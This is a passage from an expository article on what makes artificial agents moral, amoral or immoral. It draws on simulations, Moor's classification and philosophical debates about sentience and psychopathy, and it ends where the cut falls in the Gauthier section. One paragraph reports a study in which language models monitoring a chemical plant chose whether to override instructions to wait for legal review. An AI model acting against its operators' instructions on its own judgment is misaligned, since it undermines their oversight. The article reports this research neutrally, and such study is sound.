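# Moral and amoral artificial agents: the distinction and how simulations have tested it

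## What moral, amoral and immoral mean for an artificial agent

An artificial agent is a computer program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses its own actions, without a person steering each step. The agent is moral if it gives weight to moral considerations, such as the harm an action would do to someone else. It is amoral if it gives them no weight, and immoral if it knowingly does wrong. Artificial morality is the attempt to build moral agents. *Artificial Moral Agents*, by the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, describes the field's goal as building systems, with or without a robot body, that can make moral decisions and act on them. Some of the evidence about such systems comes from simulations in which researchers put a moral agent and an amoral one in the same situation and compare the results.

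In a simple example, two programs share a food store that holds ten units each morning. Each program shuts down if it gets fewer than four units that day, and keeps anything beyond four in a private reserve. If the program that draws first is moral, it takes at most six units, because the formula that ranks its options subtracts a large amount for the other program's shutdown. An amoral program takes all ten, because its formula counts only the units it uses and stores. An immoral program also takes all ten, but its formula counts the other program's shutdown as a gain.

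Now suppose the first program's reserve is already full. The amoral program takes four units, since a fifth would add nothing to its score, and leaves six for the other program. The moral program may well do the same, in which case an observer who saw only this morning could not tell the two apart. The immoral program empties the store anyway and lets the surplus rot.

The word "immoral" fits people better than programs. A thief who knows that theft is wrong and steals for the money is immoral in the ordinary sense, but the program that lets food rot has no belief about right and wrong to act against. In simulations, the word therefore usually means, more narrowly, that an agent's designers reward it for doing harm or instruct it to do so.

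Philosophers have long argued about the amoralist, who, according to the bibliography PhilPapers, can judge an act to be obligatory without having any motivation to perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes this person as apparently rational and strong-willed, so neither confusion nor weakness explains the indifference. Internalists dispute that such a person could exist, because they hold that a moral judgment brings some motivation with it. Most amoral programs differ from the amoralist in making no moral judgments at all. The encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality* uses the phrase "artificial amorality" for video games in which a player can run over pedestrians while the bystanders barely react. But one could also write a program that works out that taking ten units would be wrong, prints this conclusion, and takes them anyway. This program would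 be amoral, even though acting against its own verdict sounds immoral, because the verdict played no part in the choice.

### Conduct, reasons and responsibility

Calling an agent moral may mean that its conduct conforms to some standard, that its choices respond to moral considerations, or that others can hold it responsible for what it does. An agent seems able to have any one of these properties without the others, and much confusion about moral machines comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

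Conformity is the easiest to measure. A researcher fixes a rule, such as "leave four units", and counts how often the agent keeps it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes a descriptive sense of "morality", the code that a particular society, group or individual accepts, from a normative sense. It points out that an outsider can accept a description of the code without being committed to any way of behaving. A high score shows that the agent conforms to the code, but the code may be a poor one and needs a separate justification.

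Even when a rule is good, an agent may conform to it only by luck. Immanuel Kant made the classic version of this point in the eighteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains that he thought a right action done from self-interest is related to morality only by accident, since the same person would have acted otherwise if duty and interest had conflicted. The amoral program with the full reserve fits this description, because it would let the other program starve if its reserve were empty. Kant went further and denied moral worth even to help given out of sympathy, which many critics find hard to accept. Defining a moral agent as one whose choices give weight to moral considerations does not settle that dispute.

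A moral program can also do harm. If a faulty sensor reports fourteen units when there are only ten, the program takes ten because it calculates that four will be left over, and the other program shuts down. The selfish program caused the same outcome on the first morning. A new sensor would correct the moral program's behavior but not that of the amoral one.

To test whether an agent's choice responds to moral considerations, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the choice changes too. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham who worked on this problem with researchers from Google DeepMind, told the UAB Reporter (2026) that moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May's group proposes tests that vary relevant and irrelevant details separately.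 For example, deceiving one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when it protects a surprise party, so adding the party should change the agent's answer, while changing the day from Monday to Tuesday should not.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, ran a test of this general kind on nine large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. In one scenario, the model monitors a chemical plant where a leak is developing. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause a harmful spill. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of the scenario with the same facts and figures, combined each with five levels of severity, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a nearby school, and ran each combination a hundred times. Without marking either choice as correct,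 they checked whether the rate of intervening stayed stable under rewording, moved in only one direction as severity increased, and stayed away from 50%. In further runs, they checked whether the model avoided an option that every party ranked below another permitted one. No model passed across all three scenarios, and in the worst case rewording alone changed the intervention rate by 99 percentage points.

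That result, where it occurs, is strong evidence against competence, but a pass would be weaker evidence for it. A program that always picked the profitable action, whatever the wording or stakes, would be perfectly stable and decisive, yet amoral. Libert and colleagues accept something close to this when they call their conditions a floor that does not cover moral content.

Models that fail here may still be able to find the moral considerations in a case. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared marking schemes for moral analyses, some written by leading models and others by people. The models' schemes captured 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in the human ones and contained at least 2.26 times as many distinct considerations. This is evidence that the models can spot morally relevant facts and turn them into considerations. Weighing the considerations and acting on the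 result are further steps. A system could be excellent at listing considerations and still act according to how the question was phrased, in which case it would look rather like the philosophers' amoralist.

Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Agent*, a teaching resource from the University of Texas, defines a moral agent as one that can tell right from wrong and is answerable for what it does. Causing an outcome is not enough to make an agent answerable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of young children, who cause many things but lack the capacities that moral responsibility requires. Haksar (1998), in *Agents versus recipients*, allows for a weak sense of moral agency that would include robots and corporations, which feel nothing.

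Engineers often use a weak sense of "agent" too. In *Minimum levels of interpretability for artificial moral agents*, Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2024) adopt a functional view on which an agent must interact with its environment, have some independence, and adapt. A purely selfish program can meet all three conditions, so they help to determine whether something is an agent, but not whether it is a moral one in the sense of giving weight to moral considerations. Simulations of moral and amoral agents study what enters into an agent's choice, so they don't require an agent that can be blamed.

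### Moor's four classes

The philosopher James Moor developed the best-known classification of artificial agents in this area. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) starts with ethical-impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So are the robot jockeys that ride racing camels in Qatar, because they reduce the demand for exploited children. The consequences can change while the machine stays the same. Moor imagines a program that stores years as two digits, works well through 1999, and does damage from 2000 onward because it places the new dates before the old ones.

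An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are the cockpit device that warns a pilot of approaching ground and the cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right amount. An agent with unethical behavior built in is an implicit unethical agent, such as a computer that a virus has configured to send spam.

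Explicit ethical agents can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. In Moor's phrase, they act from ethics, not just according to it. In 2009 Moor had to take his examples from fiction. He chose the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before acting, the first of which forbids injuring a human being. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, make ethical judgments too, but they also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for thoughts that are about something).

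The selfish program at the food store is an ethical-impact agent, since the amount it draws decides whether the other program runs. If the store had a valve that never released more than six units to one user, the store and program together would be an implicit ethical agent, like a cash machine. The program would still rank its options selfishly, however, and this would show if the valve broke. The moral program, with its deduction for the other's shutdown, is harder to classify. Its designers chose the size of the deduction, which suggests that it is an implicit agent, but it weighs that harm afresh in each situation, which is part of what explicit agents do. Moor (2007) conceded in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of the essay, that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may in some cases be a matter of degree, and many of the moral agents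 in simulations fall somewhere between the two.

Language models are harder to classify. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, counts most current AI, from autonomous vehicles to content filters, as implicit, arguing that its moral behaviour consists of hard-coded safety constraints. That description suits a collision alarm but fits a language model poorly, because the model's moral verdicts emerge from training and are not written line by line. Moor proposed recognising a competent explicit agent by asking it for justifications and checking whether they matched those of good human decision-makers. Language models have made that test much too easy to pass. May told the UAB Reporter that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times* ethics column, but that this shows little more than that the AI's advice sounds plausible.

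### Social emotions and empathy

In people, moral considerations often come with emotions. Social emotions are directed at others or at one's standing with them, such as guilt over taking a neighbour's share of food, shame at being seen taking it, sympathy for the neighbour, or gratitude to a neighbour who left some. Fear of running out of food is an emotion but not a social one. When researchers give a program "guilt", they normally mean a number that goes up after certain actions and alters later choices. There is disagreement about whether a moral agent needs real feeling or whether such a number could be enough.

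Empathy can be cognitive, which means knowing what state another agent is in, or affective, which means having one's own state changed by the other's. A program at the food store has a minimal form of cognitive empathy if it can infer from the other agent's slowing movements that the other is short of food. It has affective empathy if its own hunger variable rises as the other's supply runs down.

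Moor worried that robots without empathy would overlook human needs. As a partial remedy, he suggested a database of those needs and their behavioural signs, so that a robot could infer emotions it does not feel. This would amount to cognitive empathy without affective empathy. Cognitive empathy alone does not determine whose interests an agent serves. The immoral program can use it to pick the morning on which an empty store will do the most damage, and the amoral program can use it to predict how much the other will draw. Affective empathy links the two agents' welfare more directly, but a program that gets relief whenever the hunger it picks up from the other agent falls may get that relief more easily by switching off the sensor than by sharing the food.

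### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Tit-for-Tat

The food store is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if they all act selfishly. Researchers mostly study such situations in a simplified form, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each receives points that depend on both choices. The usual points for an agent are as follows.

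| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | R (reward) = 3 | S (sucker) = 0 |
| **Agent defects** | T (temptation) = 5 | P (punishment) = 1 |

An agent gets 5 points instead of 3 by defecting if the other agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. In a single round, an egoist, meaning a simulated agent built to seek only its own points, therefore defects. But two defectors get only 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3 each. An agent that gives enough weight to the other's points may cooperate, even though it would get more points by defecting.

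Repeating the game can change which choice is best, because a choice now can affect what the other agent does later. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs for tournaments of the repeated game, which he described in a 1984 book. A very simple program called Tit-for-Tat did notably well. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's previous move. Over ten rounds, two Tit-for-Tat programs earn 30 points each, while two programs that always defect earn 10 each. When Tit-for-Tat plays a constant defector, it loses the first round and then defects too, ending with 9 points to the defector's 14. In a group with two programs of each kind, where every program plays every other, each Tit-for-Tat program totals 48 points and each defector 38, although Tit-for-Tat never outscores its opponent in any match.

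How far self-interest alone supports cooperation depends on the probability of another round, *w*. Against Tit-for-Tat, steady cooperation earns 3/(1 − *w*) points on average. Constant defection earns 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), which is no better once *w* reaches one half. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5/(1 − *w*²), which is no better once *w* reaches two thirds. When *w* is at least two thirds, no strategy does better against Tit-for-Tat than cooperating every time. An egoist that calculates will therefore cooperate with Tit-for-Tat without giving its welfare any weight, just as the program with the full reserve left food behind.

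Studies differ on whether their egoist calculates in this way or simply always defects. The difference matters a great deal in the repeated game, where a constant defector serves its own interests poorly if it could have earned three points a round for many rounds. Tit-for-Tat's success is also limited as evidence about morality. According to *Artificial Morality*, it shows only that the strategy is an equilibrium, meaning that playing it is rational if enough others do. The repeated game has infinitely many other equilibrium strategies, and the scores do not show which of them would make a good moral norm.

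### Agents that learn and agents that read

Tit-for-Tat follows a rule that a person wrote, whereas a reinforcement learning program finds its own rule by trial and error. It keeps an estimate of how much reward each action will bring in each situation, mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another at random. After each action, it adds the reward it received to the most it expects from the next situation, usually counting later rewards for somewhat less than immediate ones. It then shifts its estimate for that action a little toward the total. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the situation might be the pair of moves from the last round, and the reward might be the points from the table. A learner with only those points as its reward is amoral by construction, even if it learns to cooperate. A researcher can make a moral counterpart by adding to the reward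 a number for acting well.

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads a description of the situation and chooses the action. The model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues, and usually trained further to follow instructions. The surrounding program sends the model the rules and the history of play, picks the chosen move out of the reply and carries it out. The model need not learn anything during the game, so researchers can try to make it moral or amoral by training it beforehand or just by changing the written instructions. Its choices also depend on things with no moral content, so Libert and colleagues study the model, its surrounding program, its tools and its sampling settings as a single unit. They found that changing only the temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into the model's choice of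 words, could move the rate of violations by up to 48 percentage points. A simulation that compares a moral language-model agent with an amoral one has to hold all of this fixed, or the difference it reports may come from the settings.

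## Whether an agent without feelings can be moral

The moral program at the food store subtracts a large amount for the other program's shutdown, but presumably feels nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether such a subtraction can count as weighing a moral consideration or only imitates what a being with feelings does.

The dispute is about two kinds of experience, phenomenal consciousness and sentience. An agent has phenomenal consciousness if its experiences feel some way to it. Most writers on this question use "sentience" to mean the capacity to feel at least pleasure and pain. In people, guilt and sympathy are feelings, so an agent without sentience could have only a substitute for them.

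### Sentiment and reason as moral motives

David Hume and Immanuel Kant gave different accounts of what moves a person to do right. Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, so if moral judgments do move people, a sentiment or passion must also be involved. Someone who knows that a neighbour is starving and that sharing would help may still eat dinner alone if the neighbour's hunger doesn't matter to them. On this sentimentalist account, a reasoner with no emotions would be amoral, because it could have every true belief about harm and no motive to prevent any of it.

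That verdict depends on what a passion is. If passions have to be felt, a program without feelings has none. But Semler (2025) points out in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that many present-day followers of Hume define a desire by its function, as whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. In Semler's example, a person wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, and this wanting need not feel like anything. Hume too thought that some passions are so calm that people know them mostly by their effects. By the functional standard, the food-store program's deduction looks rather like a desire that the other program keep running.

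Kant denied that moral motivation has to start from a desire. He thought that a moral requirement binds any rational being, whatever it feels. If an agent sees that it could not will its principle of action as a law for everyone, that is reason enough to drop the principle. Suppose a program works out that if every program emptied the store, no second program would run. It concludes that it cannot will emptying the store as a general rule, and for that reason takes six units instead. A rationalist would not object that the program lacks sympathy. A sentimentalist would ask why that conclusion moves the program to act. Some line of code connects the verdict to the action, and the two would disagree about whether that line is a disguised desire or reason governing conduct.

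The Kantian test is still hard to pass because the agent has to give the principle to itself, and the food-store program got its deduction from its designers. Some Kantians think a machine without consciousness could meet the standard by adopting universalizable principles of its own and treating people as ends. Others object that a machine has no inclinations for duty to overcome. *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (Arvan, 2022) quotes Haksar's encyclopedia entry on the range of views. The Kantian view requires an agent to be able to rise above its passions and act for the sake of the moral law. On an intermediate view, acting from altruistic impulses is enough. A sympathetic child with no grasp of principle could pass the intermediate test and fail the Kantian one, while an emotionless reasoner might do the reverse.

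### Véliz's argument from sentience

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, sides with Hume in arguing that algorithms cannot be moral agents. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary physical duplicate of a person that has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray friends and apologise just as people do, but without feeling remorse or pleasure. Véliz regards today's algorithms as partial zombies because they can replace people in some tasks, such as selecting job candidates, but don't resemble them overall.

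1. A moral agent must be autonomous, in the sense of governing itself in response to reasons, and accountable to others for what it does.
2. Autonomy and accountability both require the agent to understand what it is to harm or benefit someone, and to care about it.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can understand and care in this way.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. Therefore, algorithms are not moral agents.

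Véliz goes through eight meanings that philosophers have given to "autonomy" and sets most of them aside. One is independence from human help, which even a tornado has. For Véliz, the autonomy that matters is the ability to reflect on one's aims and change them for a reason. Véliz imagines a robot that sees a person struggling with groceries and offers to carry them. Véliz argues that the struggle is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason, because the robot has no desire to relieve the person's arms and no idea how aching arms feel. For an algorithm, values are at most items on a list, perhaps with a number for their weight, and the moral program at the food store represents them in exactly this way.

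Some of Véliz's evidence is out of date. The claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons seemed safe in 2021, but a user can now tell a language model that a plan would hurt someone, and the model will often revise the plan and cite the harm, or refuse to help. Véliz could answer that the model reacts to words much as the robot reacts to the groceries. But then observable behavior would no longer support the argument, which would rest entirely on the claim that an agent cannot understand harm unless it can feel. Véliz requires only a general sense of pain and pleasure, which is enough for someone who has never given birth to empathise with labour pain.

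One objection is that algorithms are not yet intelligent enough to be moral. A chess program cannot give up chess for charity work because it has no other skills, but a program with general intelligence might. Véliz has three replies. First, if the chess program morally opposed its work and could act on this, it could at least switch itself off in protest. Second, intelligence seems to be largely independent of goals, a view known as the orthogonality thesis, so a very intelligent machine might not pursue anything that people value. Third, psychopaths often have normal or high intelligence but lack moral emotions.

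The point about protest assumes that a program that objected could override its programming, but a person in a locked room could not act on an objection either. The orthogonality thesis does show that intelligence alone would not make a machine moral, but not that sentience is the missing ingredient. If nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, then an intelligent machine that feels nothing could have other people's welfare as its final goal, and the question would again be whether this counts as caring.

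Véliz also considers the functionalist's objection that anything which behaves like a moral agent in every respect is one. Part of the reply is that instructions can only be proxies for moral reasons. A programmer who wants to prevent suffering might tell a machine never to make people cry, and the machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. In a similar case from Arvan, a machine that took screaming and weeping as a sign that a preference should be ignored would free prisoners, oppose the Normandy landings and stop parents from sending children to their rooms. These are good objections to crude rules, but a sentient machine with the same rules would make the same mistakes. Véliz's more important worry is practical. If people blame the algorithm, its designers and owners escape blame, and punishing a thing that values nothing is only for show. This is a reason to be careful about calling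 algorithms moral agents, but it is not evidence that they could never be.

### Moral agency at a chosen level of description

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) reach the opposite conclusion by setting much weaker conditions for moral agency. They define an agent relative to a level of abstraction, the set of features that an observer decides to look at. Something is an agent at a given level if it is interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). An agent is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil. They argue that some software meets these conditions and is therefore a moral agent, even if it has no feelings, mental states, free will or responsibility. They call this "mind-less morality".

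They also suggest how to evaluate such an agent. The observer sets a threshold on the observed features, and the agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and morally evil if any action violates it. At the food store, the observer might track the number of units left and set the threshold at four. The selfish program counts as evil on the morning it takes all ten, but it counts as good if the observer watches it only on mornings when its reserve is full. The moral program counts as evil once a faulty sensor leads it to empty the store. This method measures conduct precisely but cannot separate an amoral agent from an immoral one, because both empty the store. To distinguish them, the observer has to choose a level that includes the programs' formulas, where the threshold could apply to the weight each formula gives to the other program's shutdown.

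Whether something counts as an agent can also depend on the choice of level. In *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, Jackson and Williams (2021) describe a robot that learns from experience. Its user sees it learn, so at the user's level it is adaptable. Its developer knows that fixed code produces the learning, and at that level the rules never change, so the robot isn't an agent. In their view, even a deep neural network isn't an agent at the developer's level. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* argues similarly, against Floridi and Sanders, that if the table controlling an agent cannot change, then at the designer's level it is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for it.

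Floridi and Sanders can accept much of this, because they separate being the source of a moral action from being responsible for it. According to a review of *The Cambridge Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Floridi, who contributed to the collection, grants that robots and corporations lack moral responsibility but thinks that people can hold them accountable and censure them. Véliz rejects the separation, arguing that calling someone a moral agent already treats them as a fit target for praise or blame. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* likewise treats accountability as part of the idea of moral agency. Much of this disagreement is about how to use the term "moral agent", since Véliz does not deny that software does harm and Floridi and Sanders do not claim that it feels guilty. But Floridi and Sanders's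 definition makes both food-store programs moral agents if they can adapt, so it cannot be the basis for calling one moral and the other amoral.

### Acting from morality without consciousness

Semler also argues that an agent without feelings can be moral, but uses a stricter standard, on which a moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does.

1. The key capacities for moral agency are intentional action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.
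2. An entity could have each of these capacities without phenomenal consciousness.
3. So an entity without consciousness could be a moral agent.

Semler relies on the standard view of action, which holds that an agent acts intentionally when its beliefs, desires and intentions cause its behaviour in the right way. These states often involve no conscious experience. For example, a traveller who packs a passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but has no experience of believing it.

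Moral concepts look harder to grasp without feelings, because pain is among the most important of them. Semler distinguishes between knowing what pain feels like and knowing that others are in pain, that they want it to stop, and how it affects what they do. Semler argues that an agent needs only the second kind of knowledge to work out its obligations. Critics compare such an agent to a blind person who can detect the frequency of red light but cannot grasp why red affects people's moods. Semler answers that the blind person still has the concept of red and can learn how the color affects others.

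Semler uses the case of Aleks to separate the parts of responsiveness to reasons. Aleks can take a quick path home and injure a bystander, or a slower one on which nobody gets hurt. He has to notice that the quick path would injure someone, count that as a reason against it, and change his route because of it. He must also be disposed to choose differently if the morally relevant facts were different. The moral program at the food store does a little of this, since it detects how many units are left, counts the other agent's shutdown against an option, and adjusts how much it draws.

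The food-store program does much less well on understanding. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of abilities, which includes following someone's explanation of why an act is wrong, explaining it in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. The program can do none of these things. Language models can do all of them at least some of the time, but the unstable choices that Libert and colleagues found suggest that this ability does not reliably control what the models do. Semler does not claim that any existing system is a moral agent.

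Véliz and Semler disagree about whether understanding requires some minimum of felt experience. Semler argues that having a little experience does not explain how people understand lives very different from their own. Someone who has felt ordinary sadness cannot claim on that basis to understand depression, and people can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without any idea of what its pain is like. Semler then imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, correctly explains why this was wrong, and offers compensation. Semler finds it unclear why the zombie's lack of feeling should excuse it.

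The argument's weak point is that the people in these examples all feel something. Perhaps they learned from their own pain what kind of thing matters, and then extended the lesson to depression and octopuses by reasoning. Semler admits that no known entity has moral understanding without consciousness, so the conclusion remains partly speculative. The zombie cannot serve as the missing example, because its inventor only stipulates that it functions like a person. Still, Véliz needs to explain what firsthand feeling adds, and saying that it lets the agent really understand only restates the claim.

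In a related debate about human responsibility, the philosopher Neil Levy holds that only access consciousness matters, which means that information is available for reasoning and action, whether or not it feels like anything. *Equal Rights for Zombies?* (Madva, 2019) argues against this view. *Responsibility and Consciousness* (King and Carruthers, 2022) concludes that consciousness is relevant to moral responsibility but not necessary for it.

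Feeling could matter in other ways even if moral agency doesn't require it. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) supposes that engineers have built agents that act from morality without felt emotion, and thinks people should still care whether such an agent or a human makes a decision. These agents could not be wronged as people can, and they would have at most functional equivalents of emotions, which matters in relationships and for some kinds of responsibility. Someone who doesn't think the machine is amoral might still reasonably want a human to make a certain decision.

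### The argument from psychopathy

Some robot ethicists argue on more empirical grounds that feeling matters for morality, using people with psychopathy as the human model of an emotionless machine.

1. People with psychopathy can state moral rules and reason well, but they lack guilt and empathy.
2. They do not treat moral rules as reasons, and many of them harm others.
3. The missing emotions explain this failure.
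4. A machine that follows rules without emotions is like them in the relevant respect.
5. So such a machine would not be a moral agent, and it might be dangerous.

Those who find this argument convincing worry especially about military robots. One proposed remedy is to build robots that learn to display emotions convincingly, on the grounds that people also judge each other's morality by appearances. But people with psychopathy can be charming and fake remorse, so if the danger is that robots would resemble them, a convincing display offers little protection.

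The observation about people is fairly secure, but the explanation is much less certain. Researchers have also linked psychopathy to weak fear responses, poor impulse control and difficulty in learning from punishment, any of which could lead someone to hurt others. A person who does not learn from punishment may keep offending even if guilt has little to do with it, and a person who cannot control an impulse may break a rule they accept. Semler makes the point more generally, citing work that finds a wide range of deficits in rational self-governance, and adds that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly rather than amoral agents.

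Philosophers have tried to separate the causes by comparing psychopathy with autism. Jeanette Kennett argued that autistic people lack empathy but still make moral judgments and deliberate about them, so morality does not require empathy. Elisa Aaltola replied that Kennett had not distinguished between two kinds of empathy. On Aaltola's account, autistic people have high affective empathy and low cognitive empathy, while psychopaths have the reverse, so affective empathy is the kind that matters for morality. Both arguments rest on broad generalisations about varied groups of people. Neither comparison includes the case that would decide the matter, which is a person with cognitive empathy, no affective empathy, and otherwise typical fear, self-control and learning.

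The comparison between psychopaths and machines is also loose. A psychopath has appetites, gets angry and bored, and can gain from exploiting others. A machine without emotions has no anger or greed, and whether it does harm depends on its goals. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because fear and frustration would not distort their decisions. This would be somewhat reassuring if the weapons had good goals and could recognise civilians.

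Psychopathy does not straightforwardly support Véliz's own thesis either, because psychopaths are sentient. Véliz responds that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, and that nobody can feel guilt without being able to feel. Véliz also cites a correlation between callousness and pain tolerance, and suggests that psychopaths may be less sentient than others. If so, feeling less pain themselves might make them indifferent to other people's pain, but the correlation could also have a common cause. The evidence from psychopathy is most relevant to whether moral agents need social emotions, and does little to show whether a functional substitute for those emotions would be enough.

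### Values grounded in a robot's own body

In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) propose building a substitute for feelings from the bottom up. They argue that to follow external rules, such as Asimov's laws, a robot would have to understand them fully, perceive every situation accurately and reason perfectly. They would start instead from what is good or bad for the robot. Its body has simulated hormones and essential variables that it must regulate, and these give it values of its own. If it can connect other agents' reactions to those values, it can learn what is good or bad for them too.

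Their model of emotion calculates the overall value of an emotional state, *V*, as hope minus fear plus relief minus frustration. After an event, the value of the new state is the value of what happened minus the value of what the robot expected. A robot that expects an event worth −4 and gets one worth −1 ends up at +3, which is relief. Shame and pride are the social versions of fear and hope. Shame is the expectation of social punishment, and pride is the expectation of social reward.

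This kind of shame alone would not make a robot moral. A food-store program that predicted a scolding might take six units when others were watching and ten when they were not. Balkenius and colleagues therefore add learning by observation. In their main example, a robot sees one agent hit another, who cries out. The robot detects the cry, works out from the movements who caused it, and lowers the value it assigns to hitting, as if it had hit someone itself and got a bad result. It would then avoid hitting even when no one was watching. It also stores pairs of actions and outcomes, which it can search in reverse to find an action that would help the victim, and it infers others' goals from their movements. The researchers list seven competences, from bodily values to understanding others' goals.

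The proposal is a design, not an experiment, and it leaves some difficulties unresolved. A robot that sees someone hit might lower its opinion of either the attacker or the victim, and Balkenius and colleagues say that both happen. They cite a classic study in which young children who had watched an adult attack a doll became more likely to attack it themselves. A robot that learns by watching could also pick up aggression, and they accept that its morality would depend on where it spent its formative years. They also doubt that a minimal robot could learn why flying a flag upside down might be terrible, since the movement does not show what the flag means.

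Balkenius and colleagues think that such robots would be true moral agents within the scope of their experience. Véliz would presumably ask whether a falling energy level hurts them. She allows that a machine may need a body like ours before it can feel, but a body with regulated variables doesn't guarantee feeling. If it did, a thermostat with a battery would feel something. On the functional reading of Hume, the robots qualify as moral agents because their evaluations of harm come from their own history and move them to act.

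### Social machines that are amoral

Giving a machine social abilities is different from making it moral. Jackson and Williams define a social action by its effect on "face", a term from the study of politeness for a person's wish to be approved of and not imposed on. A compliment supports the listener's face, while a request or an insult threatens it. Following Floridi and Sanders, they define a moral action as one that does good or harm. They argue that people can perceive a machine as capable of one kind of action and not the other. Their example of an amoral social agent is Kismet, an expressive robot built at MIT that could look happy or disgusted when someone came in but could do little else. Their example of an asocial moral agent is a self-driving car, which may have to choose whom to endanger but communicates little beyond its turn signals.

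Jackson and Williams use "amoral" to mean barely able to do good or harm, and Kismet is amoral in this sense. An agent that is amoral in the sense used for the food-store program can still do enormous damage. Jackson and Williams count the self-driving car as moral because its choices affect lives, even if its software gives those lives no weight. Their examples show that emotional display is a poor guide to whether an agent is moral or amoral in their sense, since Kismet displays emotion but can do little harm, while the car can do serious harm and displays no emotion. Few agents may be amoral in this sense. Jackson and Williams cite evidence that a robot can weaken people's application of moral norms merely by asking certain questions, so even a machine that only talks can have moral effects.

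### What a simulation could show

If Véliz is right, no simulation made of unfeeling programs contains a moral agent. Researchers could increase the weight a program gives to another agent's welfare and count how many more units it leaves, but they would be comparing two tools with different lists of values. If a "guilt" variable increased cooperation, that would be evidence of the variable's effects, and perhaps a hint about the role guilt plays in people.

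A simulation could settle more on Floridi and Sanders's view, because that view leaves no question about feelings to answer. Researchers would state which features they observe, set a threshold, and count violations to determine which agents are good. Jackson and Williams would also require them to say whose level of description they are using. An experiment in which people rate a robot's behavior tests how moral or social the robot is to its users, but a developer who reads its code may judge it differently.

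On Semler's account, counting an agent's good actions is not enough to test for moral agency, since it could perform them for the wrong reasons. A simulation would also have to vary the morally relevant facts, as May's group proposes, introduce cases new to the agent, and check that its choices match its explanations. Passing these tests would be evidence of moral agency without consciousness only if the agent lacked consciousness, which the simulation cannot establish.

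A Kantian would want to see an agent keep to its principle even when doing so loses it points and no term in its formula rewards sympathy. Even that would not show that the agent gave itself the principle. A functional Humean would predict that two agents with identical beliefs and reasoning powers will act differently if only one has a standing desire for others' welfare. This comparison is easy to program but nearly impossible to set up with people. Balkenius and colleagues suggest raising robots in different social surroundings and comparing how they respond when one agent hits another. A useful control would be a robot with the same body and training time that follows a fixed rule against hitting. If it differed from the other robots only in familiar situations, there would be little reason to think that bodily values help a robot cope with unfamiliar situations.

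Simulation could help most with the argument from psychopathy, because a programmer can separate traits that occur together in people. Researchers could make two copies of an agent, removing only guilt and affective empathy from the first, and only fear, impulse control and the ability to learn from punishment from the second. If the first copy still treated others well and the second began to harm them, a lack of guilt and empathy would not explain the harm, at least in that model. Computational models of psychopathy and proposals for artificial empathy are informative to the extent that they separate these traits.

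## Morality as a rule of choice: agents that accept constraints and agents that only maximise

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier described a moral agent and an amoral one, neither of which needs emotions. Both want to do as well as possible for themselves, and they differ only in the rule they use to choose. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that the moral agent can do better than the amoral one.

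The argument is a reply to the Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who sees no reason to keep an agreement once he would gain more by breaking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes David Hume's example of what happens when everyone thinks this way. Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and both would gain by helping each other harvest it. The farmer whose corn ripens later would have to help first, but he expects no help in return once his neighbour's corn is in, so neither helps and both lose their harvests.

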